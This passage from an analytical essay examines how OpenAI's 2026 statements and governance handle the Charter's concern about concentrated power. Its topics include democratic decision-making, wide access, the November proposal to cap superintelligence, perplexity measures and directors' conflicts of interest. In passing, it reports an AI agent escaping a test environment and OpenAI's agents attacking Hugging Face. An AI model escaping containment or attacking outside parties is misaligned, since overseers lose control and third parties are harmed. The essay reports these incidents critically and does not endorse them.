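Altman's post has no equivalent of the Charter's sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", or of the promise after it to minimize conflicts of interest. The post mentions the nonprofit only once, as a source of money for dealing with AI's risks, and does not say that the nonprofit controls the company.

The closest equivalent to the stop-and-assist clause is a sentence under resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old clause in that it could apply to any serious safety or social problem, whichever developer is ahead. But it is only a prediction that OpenAI will cooperate. It doesn't specify what would trigger that cooperation, and it includes no commitment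 to stop competing or to help a rival win.

This omission matters more now than it would have in 2018. Not for Private Gain pointed to a recent interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is roughly right, several of OpenAI's rivals may already be within two years of AGI, the period the Charter mentions in its typical trigger. Whether the clause applied would then depend on whether a rival was likely to get there first and whether OpenAI considered that rival "value-aligned".

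### The call for democratic decisions

Altman's most original addition is in the second sentence of the democratization principle, where he wrote that giving everyone access was not enough and that "key decisions about AI" should follow democratic processes and egalitarian principles. This is very different from the five-person panel he suggested in 2015, although the phrase "not just made by AI labs" still leaves the companies a role in those decisions.

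He did not say which decisions were key or which processes he had in mind. OpenAI gave some of these details in June. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) named governments, workers, independent experts and the public among those who should shape AI's future, and ruled out "any one company or organization". OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published two days later, called for a federal framework based on existing state safety laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the federal body that tests AI models), and a national plan for resilience.

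These proposals for ordinary safety legislation would give voters' representatives a say over dangerous capabilities, but they have much less to do with who holds power. The policy agenda of 3 June repeats Altman's pledge to resist consolidation, without the sentence about democratic decisions. The cut means little in itself, because OpenAI shortened the other principles too. More significantly, none of the priorities that follow would limit how much power a company or government could gain through AI. They cover model safety, young people, education, jobs, deepfakes and data centers. The proposals that come closest are public wealth funds, which could spread AI's profits, and a request that the federal center monitor progress towards AI that improves itself.

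OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. This would move decisions away from states such as California, where legislators have been quicker than Congress to regulate AI. It would not affect the attorneys general's authority over charities, which has a different legal basis.

Critics compared this enthusiasm for democracy with OpenAI's lobbying, though they were writing about a separate policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published the same month as the principles. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* found "a deep chasm" between the company's public language and its political activity. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* gave the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside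 audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and created a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. The legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did. The policy paper proposes several similar measures.

Asking a governor for a veto is a normal part of democratic politics, and according to the second article, OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state regulating the subject. But the public cluster would have given computing power to people who do not own any, which is close to what Altman says he wants. The episode suggests that OpenAI's support for democratic decisions depends partly on which democratic body makes them.

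According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI has also suggested that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% equity stake. Taxpayers might then share in AI's profits, but the government would become a part-owner of companies it regulates and buys from, which could make it less willing to restrain them. Not for Private Gain raised a narrower concern, that OpenAI might take the shares from the nonprofit instead of issuing new ones.

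### Whether wide access disperses power

Altman's main remedy for concentrated power is to give powerful AI to as many people as possible. He explained his reasoning most fully on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit*, written with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Electric light was useful at once, but the larger benefits came later, from what people decided to do with electricity in their homes and workshops. They argued that AI should likewise help people pursue their own goals, and said that OpenAI aims to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

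They also made the safety argument that concentrated power "creates fragility", while societies that share it widely are more resilient because more people can help build defenses against whatever goes wrong. Brockman had made a similar argument in 2016.

Altman and Pachocki went further than the Charter in describing the future they wanted to avoid. They wrote that they did not want power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals", and that a good future could not be one where a few institutions controlled "most of the capability and most of the upside". "Upside" means profits. OpenAI had removed its profit caps the previous October, and Altman and Pachocki did not explain how shareholders' gains would now stay within the limits they described.

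The electricity comparison also illustrates the main objection, which is that wide access spreads the ability to do things with AI but leaves control over the AI with the provider. A farmer in the 1920s could use electricity for almost anything, but the utility still owned the power station, set the price and could cut off the supply. Someone who uses ChatGPT is in much the same position, because OpenAI can change the model, raise its price, close an account or keep a stronger system for itself.

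Providers lose that control when they publish a model's weights. OpenAI published the weights of two models in 2025, but its most powerful systems remain closed (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). It has good reasons to keep them closed, because nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous. But if OpenAI keeps them closed for safety, it can't also treat access to them as a full answer to concentrated power.

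Access still does some good. A small business with a capable model can compete with a large one, and a citizen can use AI to understand a law or challenge an official. Customers who can switch to another company's model also have some leverage over OpenAI. The benefit depends on how close the public models are to OpenAI's best internal ones. Nobody gains a great advantage if the gap is small, but if OpenAI automates its research and gets far ahead, its customers might have more capable AI than ever and still lose power relative to the company.

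Altman and Pachocki put an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals, and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They presented the automated researcher mainly as a way to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. They did not say whether anyone outside OpenAI would be able to use it.

Altman's plan for cheap access has a similar side effect. In the April principles, he acknowledged that OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying enormous amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, bringing more of its supply chain in-house and building data centers around the world. He said this was needed to make AI affordable for everyone. It may well do that, but it would also leave one company owning much of the infrastructure that everyone else depends on.

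### Liberty and safety in August

In an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August, Altman said that fear of AI might itself lead to concentrated power. He thought AI escaping human control was a real danger, but he worried that people could become so preoccupied with it that they felt a need to protect the world and would say, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". In his view, a small group might then end up in charge of AI for everyone's protection. He said, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future."

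Altman was describing other people's position. Wheatley thought the remark was "almost certainly" aimed at Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for more government regulation. This is plausible, but Altman did not name Amodei in the passages Wheatley quotes. Wheatley also wrote that Altman opposed greater regulation as a surrender of liberty. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June agenda, in which the company asked Congress for mandatory evaluations of the most capable models.

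The warning is sensible. Small groups have often used emergency powers to gain control, and a rule that only a few approved laboratories may build advanced AI would concentrate power even if it made AI safer. But Altman had accepted a similar trade in April, when he wrote that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He seems to disagree with the people he criticized about how much liberty to give up and who should decide, and he did not say how to settle either question.

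Three weeks later, Altman named a failure to keep AI aligned and an excessive concentration of power as the two things that could derail AI's progress, and he welcomed a federal safety framework, as Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. Ten days before that report, Torres (2026) had argued in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that companies that profess respect for democracy were deploying dangerous technology without people's consent. On that view, the concentration Altman fears already exists, since a few companies decide for everyone how fast to develop AI.

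### The November proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how much more capable than people AI may become. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

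They also argued briefly that, from a commercial perspective, competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a ...". OpenAI had welcomed "vibrant competition" in similar terms when it proposed in 2024 to end nonprofit control. The Charter presents competition more negatively, since OpenAI included the stop-and-assist clause because it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

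The two views are compatible, because competition can spread power and still make everyone less careful. Shared limits are meant to keep power spread out while reducing the pressure to be careless. If every laboratory had to stop at the same level until it could prove its safeguards, none would gain a decisive lead by neglecting safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued cautious companies would fall behind without such limits. OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, had come "at a real competitive cost".

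The proposal bears on the power clause because a limit on how much more capable than people AI may become would also limit its owner's advantage over everyone else. But it would not affect who uses AI below the limit, so a government with sole use of a permitted model could still dominate its citizens. And if a few leading companies wrote the limits, they could make it harder for newcomers to challenge them.

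Constantin noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". This description fits the post as it stands, since a movable limit with no starting value does not yet restrict anyone. It is less fair to the second principle, which would become a real restriction if somebody outside the companies judged the safeguards.

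Other replies concerned which measure to use. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward earlier in November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of the measures and thanked OpenAI for publishing its own scores, which was somewhat to its disadvantage.

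Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, when a model has learned to predict text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory under a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by putting more effort into the second stage.

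Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the leading ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

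Another weakness of perplexity as a check on concentrated power is that it doesn't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. If two companies had models with identical scores, but one had enough computing power to run a million copies and the other only a thousand, the first would be far more powerful.

### The first year under the 2025 agreements

In September, almost a year after the 2025 agreements, the campaigners at Not for Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. They judged OpenAI compliant on five, including the one to publish the Charter, and potentially noncompliant on three. They could only presume compliance on eight others, mostly because OpenAI had published so little information.

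The group also listed eight subjects that OpenAI should cover in its first annual report on its mission. One was how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist clause, about which it had given "little public indication" of its current view. The list did not include the power clause.

Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit does not do. But he left out the nonprofit's duty to supervise the PBC, the main reason the attorneys general wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

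OpenAI has also lost employees who might have raised the subject. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, counts four safety-focused teams that the company dissolved in about two years, including AGI Readiness, Rosie Campbell's former team.

OpenAI did fill one important gap. The agreements gave the nonprofit a year to find a second director who, like Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. The *Report Card* called this the bare minimum and suggested that OpenAI was seeking good publicity after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That may have been part of the motive, but OpenAI made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline and chose someone with expertise in the subject.

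Christiano has no duty to the PBC's shareholders, so he can object to a profitable contract without a conflict between two roles. But he and Kolter are only two of the 11 directors. They could make the board discuss whether a deal concentrated power, but they would need at least four other directors to stop the deal.

### Directors' business interests

Many of those colleagues have other financial ties to OpenAI's business. Most of the *Report Card*'s examples come from evidence in the Musk trial. Not for Private Gain adds the two directors who joined both boards in July.

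| Person | Position at OpenAI | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras | $20 billion contract, about two months after the agreement with California |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | About $1.7 billion of the fusion company Helion | Talks about buying its electricity |
| Greg Brockman | President | Shares in Cerebras | The same contract |
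| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Shares in Cerebras | The same contract |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Chief executive of Sierra | "Frontier Partner" of OpenAI |
| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Directors on both boards | Each runs a company | Both companies are significant customers |

Altman holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The *Report Card* calls this "self-dealing". The figures do not show that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone voted on a deal in which they had an interest. OpenAI might have chosen Cerebras because it needed the chips.

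However, the Charter requires more than the absence of wrongdoing, because in it OpenAI promised to "always diligently act to minimize" such conflicts. A company trying to minimize them would struggle to explain why its chief executive has so many, or why it chose the heads of two customers as new directors in the first year of the agreements. OpenAI could reply that few people understand the industry well without investing in it, and that these interests do not compromise broad benefit. That reply is weakest for the directors who run customers, because if a contract might give a customer too much power, they would be judging it as customers themselves.

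Officials have started to look at Altman's interests. The *Report Card* mentions an investigation by the House Oversight Committee and a letter from ten state attorneys general to the Securities and Exchange Commission, ahead of OpenAI's planned stock market listing. The commission's job is to protect investors, so it would look at whether these deals cost shareholders money. The officials who supervise the charity are responsible for judging whether the deals compromised benefits for humanity. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, but it concerns the Hugging Face attack.

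### The missing mission report

The PBC also agreed to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission. Not for Private Gain expected the first one soon after the recapitalization's anniversary in late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it is unclear whether it had by early December. There is therefore no known mission report in which OpenAI discusses the power clause.

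Anthropic, also a PBC, has published a report of this kind. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, including "AI strengthens democracy and global stability" and "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". It ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The report is still a company's account of itself, and its foreword consists largely of impressive things that customers have done with Anthropic's models. But a report in this format could include a chapter on the distribution of power and a second opinion.

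OpenAI could write such a chapter without defining "unduly" in the abstract. It could disclose whether it has ever refused or changed a contract because the customer would have gained too much power, who made that decision, and whether the nonprofit's board knew about it.
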